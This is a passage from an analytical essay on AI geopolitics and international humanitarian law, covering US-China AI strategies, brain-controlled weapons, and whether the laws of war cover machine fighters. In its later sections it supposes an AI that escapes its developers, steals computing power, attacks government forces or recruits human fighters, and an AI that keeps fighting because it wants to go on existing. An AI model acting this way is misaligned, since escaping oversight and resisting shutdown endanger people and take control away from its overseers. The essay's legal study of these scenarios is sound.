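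Inspection could raise that confidence. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that cooperation may become possible when a model of the race includes dangers that both sides share, such as misuse and loss of control. But the payoff values are in dispute. A government that was sure it could control superintelligence might value racing alone at 5, and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

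The proposal also requires rivals to be able to tell whether anyone is running a forbidden project. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. That now seems doubtful, because the general-purpose models that companies sell for office work and programming also help with AI research, and inspectors would have to tell these uses apart inside the same data centre.

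### Restraint by the leader

Patell and Guest ask how the leader could reassure everyone else. The United States might acquire an AI that would let it "trample" other countries, their word for threatening a country's survival. It could try to convince those countries beforehand that it wouldn't. One method is costly signalling, such as making a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken. Another is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would make trampling very difficult or impossible even if a later president wanted to do it.

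A promise is credible only if whoever makes it would lose more than they gained by breaking it, and Patell and Guest accept that this is a severe problem here. An aggressive government might value world domination so much that no loss of reputation would deter it. It could make the promises its rivals wanted, then break them once it was strong enough. Intentions can also change. Rivals might believe today's leaders but still worry about their successors, or about how absolute power would change the present ones. Foreclosure guarantees would avoid both problems, but the mechanisms that Patell and Guest think might be most effective are speculative, partly because they depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

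Restraint becomes more practical when rivals are unsure of the danger. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40% chance that it would then trample others. The rival therefore puts its overall chance of being trampled at 10%. If American restraint cuts the 40% to 20%, the overall chance falls to 5%, which might be low enough to make waiting look better than war. Rivals who expect to catch up also need reassurance only until they do. But they have to see the leader's intentions, which are much harder to inspect than a data centre.

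### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose another alternative in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April 2026. They argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons as they appear, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The idea comes from the measures that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. If an attack on American AI would achieve little, and a Chinese breakthrough would not leave America helpless, neither side has much reason to strike first.

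Mazarr's own proposal is similar but adds formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI. He argues that MAIM rests on a misunderstanding of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless. MAIM instead depends on a standing threat to strike first.

Rideout can deter rivals only if they believe the defences might work. Its main weakness is that it assumes defences can withstand the leader's advantage. If superintelligence produced a decisive advantage within months, the defender would be preparing for weapons it couldn't foresee. The strategy is much more promising if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual and uneven.

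Rideout also conflicts with sabotage deterrence. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden data centres, while Hendrycks and colleagues want them visible and, in effect, vulnerable to attack. Strong protection would make a country safer from a first strike, but its rivals would lose their means of stopping it. They might see the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance and attack before the defences were complete.

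Beliefs about the speed of change affect both which strategy looks sensible and how dangerous the period will be. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the arrival of human-level AI. Those who thought the first country to get there would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Officials with the same belief might start a war over an advantage that no country could have gained.

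### Washington and Beijing begin to talk

In September 2026 the United States and China took a first step towards managing these dangers. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described talks held shortly before a summit in Washington as the two governments' first AI dialogue. China Daily (2026), in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, called the exchanges, held during trade consultations, candid and constructive.

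After the summit, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". The Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it the AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

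US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to alert the other quickly when one of its AI models is involved in a serious incident. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

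Such a channel could prevent an accidental war. If an American model escaped its developers' control and attacked Chinese networks, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. China would still have to believe the warning, which is one reason to build a habit of talking before a crisis. The channel would be much less useful against fear that a rival was close to a decisive advantage. A government secretly close to one would have no incident to report, and its rival would learn nothing from the silence. To ease that fear, the two countries would need some way to inspect each other's most advanced projects, and the agreements they announced in September did not mention one.

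## How the laws of war apply to a soldier joined to a machine

The United States and China have barely begun to agree on rules for advanced AI, but the laws of war already apply to any soldier they send to fight, with or without a brain implant. However, the diplomats who drafted those laws assumed that soldiers could put their weapons down. Brain implants are still experimental medical devices, and no army has announced using them to fire weapons, so lawyers have to reason from hypothetical cases.

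### Is the soldier a weapon?

Under Article 36, a state must review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, so it matters whether a soldier with an implant counts as one of these. The answer could also affect how an enemy treats a captured soldier, because captors may destroy a weapon but have to look after a prisoner.

Lin, Mehlman and Abney (2013), in *Enhanced Warfighters*, argued that soldiers already count as weapons. An army that released a war rhinoceros or a robot in a city would have to ask whether it could tell a soldier from a child. If a soldier's knee were replaced with a robotic one, then other parts, until even the brain was artificial, the human would at some point become a robot, but nobody could say when. Lin and colleagues thought it simplest to call the human "a weapon all along". Lawyers could then review, for example, a "berserker" drug that made soldiers attack everyone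 in sight.

This argument is too hasty. Lin and colleagues admit that a distinction can be real even if its boundary is blurred, just as some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. Lawyers could also review the drug without calling the person who takes it a weapon.

The legal scholars Luke Chircop and Rain Liivoja replied in 2018 that a person who can exercise free will is not an instrument. According to Moulin, in *No More Humans?*, they would call soldiers weapons only if someone erased that ability and left "a mere automaton or a remotely controlled biological avatar". But they accepted that brain electrodes can tie a soldier so closely to a weapon system that the soldier becomes part of a "means of warfare", a broader term than "weapon" that can cover everything an army needs to make a weapon work.

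In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke (2025) builds on their answer. She imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that a soldier controls remotely through an implant. An enemy who captured the vehicle could not fire its gun, as he could a captured rifle, because it responds only to one person's brain. Koecke concludes that the soldier is part of the weapon system and therefore part of a means of warfare. The soldier is also still a combatant, because he or she can decide what to do and switch the interface off. Sharp (2022), in *Cognitively Enhanced Humans as Both Warfighters and Weapons of War*, had also given such people two roles, but used the harsher word "weapons".

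Koecke's double status is less strange than it sounds. The American definition of a means of warfare that Moulin quotes includes "personnel", so it already covers the crew of an ordinary missile battery, and nobody thinks this makes the crew objects.

Other governments define "means" more narrowly. Britain treats it as a synonym for "weapons", and France limits it to weapons, projectiles and substances. A British or French lawyer might therefore review the machine gun and leave out the implant, which injures no enemy. Koecke objects that this would miss the danger. A gun that a soldier aims by hand and a gun that spins out of control on top of a vehicle fire the same bullets, but a soldier can reliably spare civilians only with the first. The review has to cover how the soldier and the machine choose targets together, whatever lawyers call the soldier. Mahaseth (2026), in *Means Methods and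 Machines Classifying Tech Enabled Terror Under IHL and ICL*, was still asking how Article 36 applies to an instrument that is partly human.

### Two ways to fire a gun by thought

In what Koecke calls Mode A, the soldier looks around through the vehicle's camera, chooses a target and imagines pressing a button with the right hand. The computer recognises the brain signals that go with this thought, and the gun fires.

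In Mode B the soldier watches for lawful targets in a rapid series of camera images, each shown for 200 to 500 milliseconds. When a target appears, the soldier's brain responds within about 250 to 500 milliseconds, before the soldier is aware of seeing the target. The interface fires the weapon when it detects that response. The soldier can switch the system off at any time, but can't stop a shot they don't yet know about.

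The attraction of Mode B is speed. Noll wrote in *Weaponising Neurotechnology* (2014) that the brain can spot and classify a target much faster than a computer, and Koecke repeats the claim. This may no longer be true, because image-recognition software can process dozens of video frames a second. If software can do the job as quickly, an army has little reason to join a soldier to a machine for it.

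Koecke then reviews both modes under Article 36. The gun fires ordinary bullets, so it causes no unnecessary suffering, and the remaining tests are distinction and proportionality. Mode A passes because the soldier can hesitate, look again and weigh the likely harm to civilians, as with any other remotely controlled weapon.

Mode B gives the soldier no such chance. Koecke borrows an example from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near a platoon to kill a wolf that took one of his goats. To the platoon, he looks like an enemy. A soldier in Mode A might notice the dead wolf, but in Mode B the gun may already have fired because the soldier's brain responded to the rifle.

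That alone doesn't make Mode B unlawful, since the brain's response might usually be right. Koecke therefore asks whether the soldier has meaningful human control. She uses this as a test of whether the soldier can predictably keep the attacks lawful, not as a separate legal rule. Some scholars think successful trials beforehand would be enough, but most want somebody to supervise each attack and be able to call it off.

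Koecke takes the stricter view because the duty of precaution continues after the trials end. An autonomous weapon might conceivably spare more civilians than a person would, but she argues that Mode B can't do better than Mode A, because both depend on the same soldier and only Mode A lets that soldier think. The obvious precaution is to let the soldier decide consciously. If an army says it needs the extra speed, she replies that a prohibition would slow both sides equally, and that an army can't excuse its methods by the pace it set itself.

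She then applies a three-part test from the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik. The soldier can understand how the interface works and can choose when to use it, so Mode B passes the first two parts. The third requires the soldier to be able to adjust the system during an operation and abort an attack. The soldier could limit how many targets the gun may shoot, but could not veto any particular shot. Koecke concludes that Mode B is unlawful from the outset.

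Koecke's reply about speed is the weakest step in her argument. She leaves room for lawful targeting by computers, so a soldier in Mode A might face an autonomous gun that fires without waiting for human thought. She also concedes that precautions may belong to the law on particular attacks rather than to the review of a weapon. An army could then develop Mode B but use it only where it endangered no civilians, for instance to shoot down drones over the open sea. Article 36 allows for this, since it requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon in some or all circumstances. Her conclusion is much more convincing for the case she describes, a gun aimed at people.

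Noll has a different objection to subconscious firing, which is that nobody would be applying the law, even if every shot happened to hit a lawful target. He distinguishes noticing something from recognising what it is. To recognise a person as a combatant, a soldier has to compare what he or she sees with legal criteria and should ideally be able to explain the result in words. Proportionality requires an inner argument about whether the military gain justifies the harm, and a brain signal contains no such argument. An army could review each decision before firing, but it would lose the time the interface saved.

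Koecke answers that soldiers under fire don't debate with themselves in words either. She leaves open whether someone could judge proportionality subconsciously, but objects that the soldier could neither predict nor stop the result. A nearly perfect record in tests would therefore somewhat weaken her argument but not Noll's.

Noll's standard may be too demanding. A commander can weigh the harm before an artillery bombardment, and the gunners don't have to weigh it again for each shell. Noll deliberately leaves out the commander's role to concentrate on the operator. He is more persuasive about systems that combine several brains. In one DARPA-supported study, researchers pooled the neural signals of a group of operators and got better results than they did from single operators. If a weapon fired on such a pooled signal, no individual would have decided to attack. According to the published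 summary of *Weaponising Neurotechnology*, today's law presupposes that the thinking takes place in a single human being and is tied to language.

### Could trials replace a veto?

An army that wanted to use Mode B could test it in a simulation. The soldier would respond subconsciously to thousands of images and then consciously to the same ones. If the two sets of answers nearly always agreed, the army might argue that the soldier didn't need a veto.

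Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images show lawful targets, and the brain's response is right 99% of the time for both targets and non-targets. The gun fires at 99 of the 100 targets. It also fires at 1% of the other 9,900 images, which is another 99 attacks, so half of the attacks are wrongful. At the pace of Mode B, the soldier would get through the 10,000 images in 33 to 83 minutes.

Real performance has been worse. Koecke cites a 2017 study in which participants had to engage people carrying guns and spare people without them. The median error rates were between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up. The table applies those rates to the same 10,000 images, assuming that errors are equally common for targets and non-targets.

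| Error rate | Correct attacks | Wrongful attacks | Wrongful share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 12% | 88 | 1,188 | 93% |

A trial could hide the problem by showing targets too often. If half of the 10,000 test images showed targets, a response that was right 99% of the time would produce 4,950 correct attacks and only 50 wrongful ones. The trial has to show targets as rarely as soldiers meet them in the field.

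The example overstates the harm in some respects, because many of the non-targets might be empty streets and several wrongful attacks might be on the same person in successive images. The arithmetic also applies to any quick search for rare targets. A soldier in Mode A who misjudged 1% of the images would do as much damage, so the case for a veto depends on people making fewer mistakes when they can look again. If a second look stopped nine out of ten wrongful shots, about ten of the 99 would remain. The strike on the school at Minab showed that people with the power to stop an attack may lack the information to use that power well.

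Trials could reasonably replace a veto where there are no civilians. In a town, most of the people in front of the camera would be civilians, so the error rate would have to be far lower than any in the 2017 study.

### Surrender and capture

A soldier who surrenders normally drops the rifle and raises both hands, but a soldier with an implant can do this and still call in a drone strike. Additional Protocol I forbids perfidy, which includes pretending to surrender to kill or capture an enemy. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, warn that a hidden implant would make this easy. They also warn that enemies who know about such implants may stop believing that anyone with one has really surrendered, and shoot people who have.

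Lubell and Al-Khateeb propose that surrendering soldiers say they have an implant, show that it is off, and give the enemy some way to check. The enemy might be able to detect whether the device is transmitting without reading the contents. They expect this check to be the hardest part to arrange, since no army wants to tell its enemy how its implants work.

An unconscious soldier can't switch off an implant, which might go on sending headquarters whatever the soldier would have seen or heard. Under Additional Protocol I, people who are wounded or have surrendered are protected as long as they abstain from hostile acts, and it would be odd to call an automatic transmission an act by an unconscious person. In the closest comparison, a wounded soldier's radio is still on, and the enemy may turn it off but may not shoot the soldier.

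Captors could have good reason to worry about a working implant. According to the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020), French regulations require a captured soldier to escape, resist pressure and try to return to combat. The Third Geneva Convention lets captors take away military equipment, which would cover a removable headset. But Additional Protocol I forbids medical procedures that a prisoner's health doesn't require, and gives prisoners the right to refuse surgery. Captors could therefore rarely remove a working implant against the prisoner's will. They could block its signals instead, perhaps by holding the prisoner in a shielded room, if this did no harm. If the device also controlled a tremor or an artificial arm, disabling it completely might be unlawful even without surgery.

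The captors also have to provide medical care, and they won't have the technical instructions for the prisoner's implants. Lubell and Al-Khateeb suggest that the captors might have to ask the prisoner's own army for information through the Red Cross, or let its doctors treat the prisoner remotely, but would prefer designers to make implants that any competent doctor could deal with. Drugs raise a similar problem. Opinio Juris' *New Technologies Symposium* (2019) describes the case of a prisoner of war who goes into withdrawal in captivity after taking performance-enhancing drugs.

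Captors might also want to use the device to extract memories or plant false ones. No army can do this today, and the existing bans on torture and on experiments on prisoners would prohibit much of it. Andrew (2025), in *Neurotechnologies and the Prevention of Torture*, examines these dangers in prisons and interrogations more generally. Lin and colleagues feared that captors might treat enhanced soldiers worse because they no longer saw them as fully human.

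### Attacks on the implant

The laws of war allow an enemy to attack military communications, and an implant that sends orders is a communications device. Lubell and Al-Khateeb imagine an electromagnetic pulse or malicious code that disables hundreds of implants at once. Disabling the implants would be a lawful aim, but it might leave the soldiers with brain damage or in terrible pain.

The law forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury, meaning more harm than it takes to put a soldier out of action. This rule could forbid an army to damage a soldier's brain with a pulse aimed at the implants, even though the army may kill the same soldier with a bullet. States accepted a similar distinction in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Whether the pulse was lawful would depend largely on the alternatives. If jamming the radio link would have silenced the implants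 just as well, the brain damage served no purpose, but the attacker has a stronger case if nothing else would have worked.

The pulse would also reach implants in medics and in soldiers already wounded, whom the law protects from attack. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule of proportionality counts harm to wounded soldiers or only harm to civilians. The 1995 ban covers only "unenhanced vision", so it might not protect a soldier who sees through an implanted camera.

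### Who intended the shot?

If the machine gun in Mode A kills a farmer, the soldier may have meant to fire, or the computer may have misread a passing thought. Anna Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, points out in a 2025 post for the Red Cross's law blog that the software that interprets brain signals adds a source of doubt absent from ordinary weapons. A prosecutor would have weaker evidence of the soldier's intent than if the soldier had pulled a trigger.

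An interface that sends information to the brain makes intent still harder to establish. Lubell and Al-Khateeb imagine an AI that detects an enemy in something the soldier has seen but not consciously noticed, and alerts the brain directly. The alert would be like a comrade's shouted warning, except that the soldier might not be able to tell it from his or her own perception. The human would officially be in the loop but might only be carrying out the machine's decision. Bioethics Today's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* notes that some patients with electrodes deep in their brains have reported feeling like an "electric doll", as if their actions were no longer their own. Soldiers might instead feel in control while the interface narrowed their options without their noticing.

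In Mode B, the soldier did not intend to kill the farmer when the gun fired. The soldier did choose to switch on a system that makes mistakes, which would be reckless in many legal systems. But war crimes under the statute of the International Criminal Court generally require intent and knowledge, so a prosecution of the soldier might fail. If it did, nobody would go to prison, though the state would still be responsible under Additional Protocol I, which covers everything its armed forces do.

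Commanders would be easier to hold responsible. They can be guilty of their troops' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did nothing. An interface that reports a soldier's mental state gives a commander more opportunities to know. A commander might also be able to act on the soldier's brain, for example by triggering a release of hormones before an attack, which Lubell and Al-Khateeb think may be equivalent to giving an order. The soldier might then be less guilty and the commander more so.

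Under the "should have known" standard, an army that collects brain data takes on a duty to respond to it, so its lawyers may advise it not to collect any. A commander also can't be expected to read all the data from 200 soldiers, and high stress is poor evidence that someone is about to commit a crime.

Gielas thinks that data on a soldier's stress and mental workload could later help to show whether the soldier acted deliberately or made an honest mistake. During combat, the same data could be a reason to pass a decision to someone less exhausted. But data on tiredness do not record what a soldier intended, and they would leave most of the doubt about the farmer's death unresolved.

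### Consent and mental privacy

The same record would give an army access to its soldiers' stress and emotions, and perhaps their intentions. Gielas warns that an army could use the record for surveillance or coercion. A soldier might want to use it as a defence in court but fear that it would hurt their chances of promotion. Asking soldiers for consent would be a weak safeguard if the person asking also gives them orders.

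The Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the French government, wants soldiers to know the risks beforehand and to agree to any augmentation, though it allows exceptions if the authorities define and justify them. It tells the armed forces to always seek reversible methods and to watch for social pressure within units. Its 17 guidelines also rule out genetic changes, anything that would endanger a soldier's return to civilian life, and any augmentation whose side effects nobody has studied. One guideline prohibits cognitive augmentation that would affect the free will a soldier needs when firing.

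Mode B with a surgical implant would clearly break that last guideline. But the committee counts something as an augmentation only if it crosses "the body barrier", so the guideline would not cover Mode B with a cap of electrodes on the scalp, even though the soldier would have no more control over the gun than with an implant. The committee acknowledged that equipment outside the body can also impair a soldier's judgment, and left the subject for later work.

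When the opinion became public in December 2020, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces said in a speech that invasive augmentation was not on the French agenda, but warned that others did not share France's scruples. Bourgois (2021), in *Yes to Iron Man, No to Spiderman!*, praised the opinion as a fundamental step. Others thought it permitted far too much. Bensaude-Vincent, Hirsch and Kostarelos (2021), in *Soldat « augmenté », humain minoré*, argued in *Le Monde* that altering a fighter's human characteristics can't be justified. The committee had supported research partly because it feared that France would fall behind. Any country can give the same reason, and if they all do, the research will go ahead everywhere, whatever their scruples.

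Informed consent should also cover what happens after the operation, which may carry more risk than the surgery. A writer for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, asks whether soldiers who accept an enhancement realise that their commanders may send them on more dangerous missions because of it. Commanders may instead hesitate to risk a soldier in whom the army has invested so much.

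### New rules or old ones?

Lloyd and Lambert (2026), in *Neurotechnology & the law*, see "profound gaps" in the law on combatant status, command responsibility and criminal liability. Lubell and Al-Khateeb are less worried, writing that the law has long adjusted to new technology and may be able to answer new questions.

Lubell and Al-Khateeb have the stronger argument on combatant status. Koecke needed no new treaty to conclude that the operator stays a combatant, and the existing rules on prisoners already cover many questions about removing implants. But there seems to be a real gap in the law on criminal liability. If a gun fires before its operator is aware of a target, a closer reading of the present rules can't settle what the operator intended.

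A total ban on military brain-computer interfaces would prevent such cases, but Gielas considers it disproportionate because it could hold back treatments for patients. She suggests following the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed one cruel use of lasers without banning others. States could prohibit only especially risky devices, such as surgical implants, or forbid any interface from controlling a weapon directly. She also proposes having independent boards certify military interfaces and making funding depend on rigorous trials.

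A ban on surgical implants would miss a version of Mode B that used a cap, and a ban on all direct control of weapons would also outlaw Mode A, which Koecke finds lawful. A narrower protocol could forbid weapons that fire at people on a brain response the operator has no chance to stop. States would give up little by accepting it now, while no army has announced such a weapon, but it would be hard to enforce because the two modes could use the same implant, vehicle and gun and differ only in their software.

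Some lawyers may want special rules for enhanced soldiers, and Yahli Shereshevsky expects people to challenge the principle that the laws of war apply equally to everyone who fights. The present rules already allow for some differences between soldiers. The duty of precaution requires armies to do whatever is feasible, so an army whose soldiers can see through smoke has to check more carefully before it shoots. This flexibility is one reason to keep a single set of rules. Another is that a separate legal class of enhanced soldiers might end up with weaker protection in captivity.

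A new agreement could be most useful for surrender, where the rule is clear but an enemy can't see whether a soldier's implant is off. States could adopt a standard signal to show that it is, as they once agreed on the white flag and the red cross. Soldiers could fake the signal, as they can fake a white flag, and an army might refuse to fit a transmitter that an enemy could use to find its troops. The risk of being found would be much smaller if the signal came on only when a soldier chose to surrender, but then it wouldn't help a soldier who was unconscious.

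## How the laws of war apply when a party is not human or has no rival

In one sense the parties to a war have never been human, because the Geneva Conventions bind states. But people give a state's orders, fight its battles and stand trial for its crimes, and the operator of a brain-controlled gun is still one of those people. If an AI replaced all these people, or if only one state were left, lawyers would first have to ask whether there was an armed conflict, because most of the laws of war apply only during one.

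The usual definition of armed conflict dates from 1995, when Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, challenged a UN tribunal's right to try him. The tribunal held that an armed conflict exists whenever states use armed force against each other, or when there is "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised armed groups or between such groups within a state. Radin and Coats (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Threshold of Non-International Armed Conflict*, report that most states accepted a similar test in the statute of the International Criminal Court.

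Almost any use of armed force between states, however brief, counts as an armed conflict, though a minority of lawyers disagree. Violence involving an armed group counts only if it is intense and the group is organised. In an armed conflict, a government may attack members of an armed group because they belong to it, while police may normally shoot only to stop an imminent threat to life. A court can convict someone of a war crime only if there was an armed conflict.

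### An AI acting for a state

If a state lets an AI run its coastal defences and the AI sinks another state's patrol boat, an armed conflict probably exists, even if the boat had no crew. The Tadić definition covers armed force between states and doesn't specify who has to fire. Many lawyers would make an exception for a stray missile that the government disowned at once. That exception would be hard to extend to autonomous forces that fought each other for months after both governments had ordered them to stop. A lawyer could call that fighting an armed conflict, whether or not a follower of Clausewitz would call it war, because the weapons belonged to two states and people nearby would need protection.

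The laws of war would bind both states but not the AI. According to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), a May 2025 draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons makes clear that these laws impose duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not on machines. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything done by "persons forming part of its armed forces". That includes the officers who deploy a machine, though not the machine itself, so a state could hardly escape responsibility by arguing that a computer had chosen the target.

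*On 'Responsible AI' in War* (Lewis 2022) sets out what those officers would have to do. Lewis argues that international law assumes its agents are human, so a state can't delegate applying the law to a machine. People must understand well enough how a system will perform in the actual circumstances. They must check beforehand that using it would be lawful, impose the limits the law requires, and revise those limits if conditions change. Afterwards, they must determine whether anyone broke the law. Outsiders, such as another state's lawyers or an international judge, must also be able to discover what happened and trace it to a state. Lewis warns of a "double black box", in which armies keep already opaque software secret.

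On this view, a state that uses an AI nobody understands is still bound by the law but no longer has the means to comply with it. Long before a machine ruled anyone, the contented officers in Zweibelson's example would fail the test, because they could no longer explain what their missile defence was doing.

Lewis presents his conditions as arguable, and they describe current law. States could agree to give machines a larger role. Software might compare 10,000 targets with a list of hospitals more reliably than a tired lawyer, and using it this way is presumably consistent with his argument as long as people remain in charge of applying the law.

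Criminal law is harder to apply because it requires intent, and the International Criminal Court can try only natural persons. An officer who sends an AI to kill civilians is guilty, because the AI is the officer's weapon. But if the officer sends it after lawful targets and it kills civilians for reasons nobody foresaw, the officer didn't intend the deaths, and no court can try the AI. The officer wouldn't be guilty as a commander either, because commanders answer for crimes their subordinates commit, and a machine that cannot be guilty has not committed a crime. The state would still owe reparation if it had broken the law, so the victims' families might receive compensation even if nobody is convicted.

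### Rules that need a human fighter

The rules that fail without a human are mostly those that protect or punish the fighter. Those that protect everyone else survive.

| Rule | When a machine does the fighting |
|---|---|
| Protection of civilians | Unchanged |
| Proportionality and precaution | Still bind the people who plan or order attacks |
| State responsibility | Unchanged |
| Criminal intent | No court can try the machine, and the people behind it may not have intended the harm |
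| Surrender | People may still surrender to a machine, but a machine that gives up has no right to be spared |
| Prisoner-of-war status | A captured machine is property, which its captors may keep, reprogram or destroy |

Losing the option to surrender matters most for an AI with aims of its own. Soldiers in a hopeless position can give up and expect to live, which is one reason battles end before everyone is dead. An AI that wanted to go on existing would have no such assurance, so it would have less reason to stop fighting. This matters less for a machine that only follows orders, because its government can tell it to stop.

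A machine can't lawfully run a prisoner-of-war camp by itself. The Third Geneva Convention requires a commissioned officer of the regular armed forces to be in charge of every such camp. This rule assumes a human captor, so it prohibits a fully automated camp, but it doesn't remove protection from prisoners held in one.

Grimal and Pollard (2020), in *"Embodied AI" and the Direct Participation in Hostilities*, ask whether only a human can be a "civilian". They imagine a robot medic that, acting without human supervision in a city battle, shoots at someone attacking its patient. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a human civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in the fighting, which means committing an act that is likely to do enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is connected to the fighting between the parties. In case of doubt,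 the ICRC presumes that a person is a protected civilian.

Grimal and Pollard reject that presumption. They would judge each case separately and add a "Turing-like test", named after Alan Turing's proposal for testing whether a machine can pass as human in conversation. They argue that the ICRC's approach would sometimes protect civilian objects more than it protects human combatants. For example, a soldier who gave the robot the benefit of the doubt might hold fire while the robot was free to shoot.

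A simpler answer under the existing treaties is that the robot is an object, because Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as a person. Soldiers may attack an object if its use makes it a military objective. The robot's shot might not make it one, because a human medic may use a weapon to defend the wounded without losing protection, and a stricter rule for robots would leave their patients less safe.

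Calling the robot a civilian would also change the proportionality calculation, because destroying it would count as a death rather than property damage. An attacker might then have to accept more risk to human beings to spare a machine, which is hard to justify unless the machine can suffer harm that matters. Giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts would not settle whether they are civilians, because companies have those rights too and nobody counts them as civilians.

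### Rebels with robots

Considering an armed group that replaces most of its fighters with machines makes it easier to judge the more extreme case of an AI that acts for nobody. To decide whether a group is organised, courts look at its command structure, logistics and discipline, and at whether it can carry out coordinated operations, apply the laws of war and speak with one voice. A group can lack some of these and still qualify. But Radin and Coats argue that it must have enough control over its members to be able to obey the law, even if it chooses not to.

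Radin and Coats imagine five people whose machines do as much damage as a rebel army. The five could easily obey the law, and the violence might be far more than the police could handle. But they doubt that the law's drafters would have regarded five people as a party to a conflict. If five are enough, the requirement of organisation hardly excludes anyone, and the test depends almost entirely on how intense the violence is.

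A group could also lose its status as a party to a conflict by losing control of its machines. Suppose it routinely releases drones that it can't adjust or recall, and that don't respond when civilians enter the area. One such attack would violate the law without changing the group's status. But if the group always fights this way, it may no longer be capable of obeying the law, and so may lose that status. This would be perverse, because the group would escape the laws of war by being reckless, though its members could still be tried for murder under ordinary law.

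Fighting between machines also complicates the test of intensity. Courts have considered casualties and destruction together without ranking them. Suppose a government and a rebel group destroy thousands of each other's cheap drones and nobody dies. If a lost drone counted as much as a lost life, this fighting could trigger rules that let the government kill the group's members. Radin and Coats call this an extreme situation and point out that the law values human life above property.

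The same clash of drones between two states would probably count as an armed conflict from the first shot. Jeremy Black's view that war involves a willingness to risk death therefore fits the law on internal conflicts better than the law on wars between states.

### An AI acting for nobody

The same example without the five people would involve only an AI that has escaped from its developers, runs on stolen computing power and uses its own drones to attack a government's forces for months. The violence may be intense enough to count as an armed conflict, and the AI would show most signs of organisation. Its copies could follow a single plan, never disobey and speak with one voice. It could perhaps obey the rules on targeting if it chose to.

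But the AI has no human members. If five people may be too few to form a collective party, a court would probably not accept one AI as a party, even if it had made many copies of itself. The court would then find no armed conflict, and the AI would have no legal duties. Legally, the government's campaign would resemble the response to a natural disaster. Compagnoni takes a similar view of violence by an AI without a freely chosen purpose.

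Even without an armed conflict, the government would have duties to people under human rights law, which often limits the use of force more strictly than the laws of war. Suppose the AI is running in a data centre where 20 people work at night. In an armed conflict, the rule of proportionality might allow a commander to bomb the building even though the workers would die. Bombing it would be much harder to justify in peacetime, and the government might have to evacuate them first or cut off the power instead. A government facing a very dangerous AI would therefore have a motive to say it was at war.

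If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese networks, nobody could face trial for war crimes, but national courts might hold its developers liable for negligence. The US government would not be responsible merely because the company was based in the United States. However, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states, so the government's responsibility would depend largely on what it knew and whether it tried to stop the attack.

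The legal position would change if the AI persuaded 200 people to fight under its orders. They would form a group with a command structure and the ability to obey the law, so a court could find that an armed conflict existed. Each recruit would then be bound by the laws of war and could be prosecuted for breaking them, but no court could try the AI that gave the orders.

### A singleton facing a revolt

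If a singleton replaced every state and one city rebelled, the fighting would not be an international armed conflict, because that requires two states. The rebels would have no right to prisoner-of-war status, and the singleton could prosecute them for taking up arms even if they had harmed no civilians. Neutrality would disappear, because no state would be left to stay out of the fighting or take in refugees. The UN Charter's ban on force between states would no longer apply either. If the singleton left separate states in place beneath it, as Bostrom's definition allows, these rules could still apply between them.

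Reciprocity would weaken too. The Geneva Conventions forbid one side to mistreat prisoners even if the other does, but an army has a strong motive to comply when the enemy holds some of its own soldiers. Rebels who captured a world government's officials would have some bargaining power, but they would have no prisoners to exchange with a machine that fought with robots.

If only one state remained, the treaties on war would be in doubt, because a treaty needs at least two parties. That state could keep the Geneva Conventions only as its own rules, which it could repeal.

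If a singleton did keep the laws of war, the most useful would be Common Article 3, which covers internal conflicts. It binds both sides and forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking and punishment without a fair trial. Additional Protocol II has more detailed rules, but it applies only when rebels control enough territory to carry out sustained operations, which a singleton would rarely permit. It also doesn't cover fighting between two armed groups, so if two provinces fought over a river, only Common Article 3 and customary rules would protect the people caught between them.

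Even Common Article 3 applies only in an armed conflict, and a singleton that crushed a revolt in an hour could argue that the violence was not protracted enough to qualify. The more powerful the singleton, the more often revolts would count as crime rather than armed conflict. In theory, this might benefit the rebels, since human rights law restricts killing more tightly than the laws of war do. But governments have long avoided admitting that they face an armed conflict, partly for fear of giving rebels legitimacy. Today other states and international courts can contradict them, but a singleton would have no one outside it to do so.

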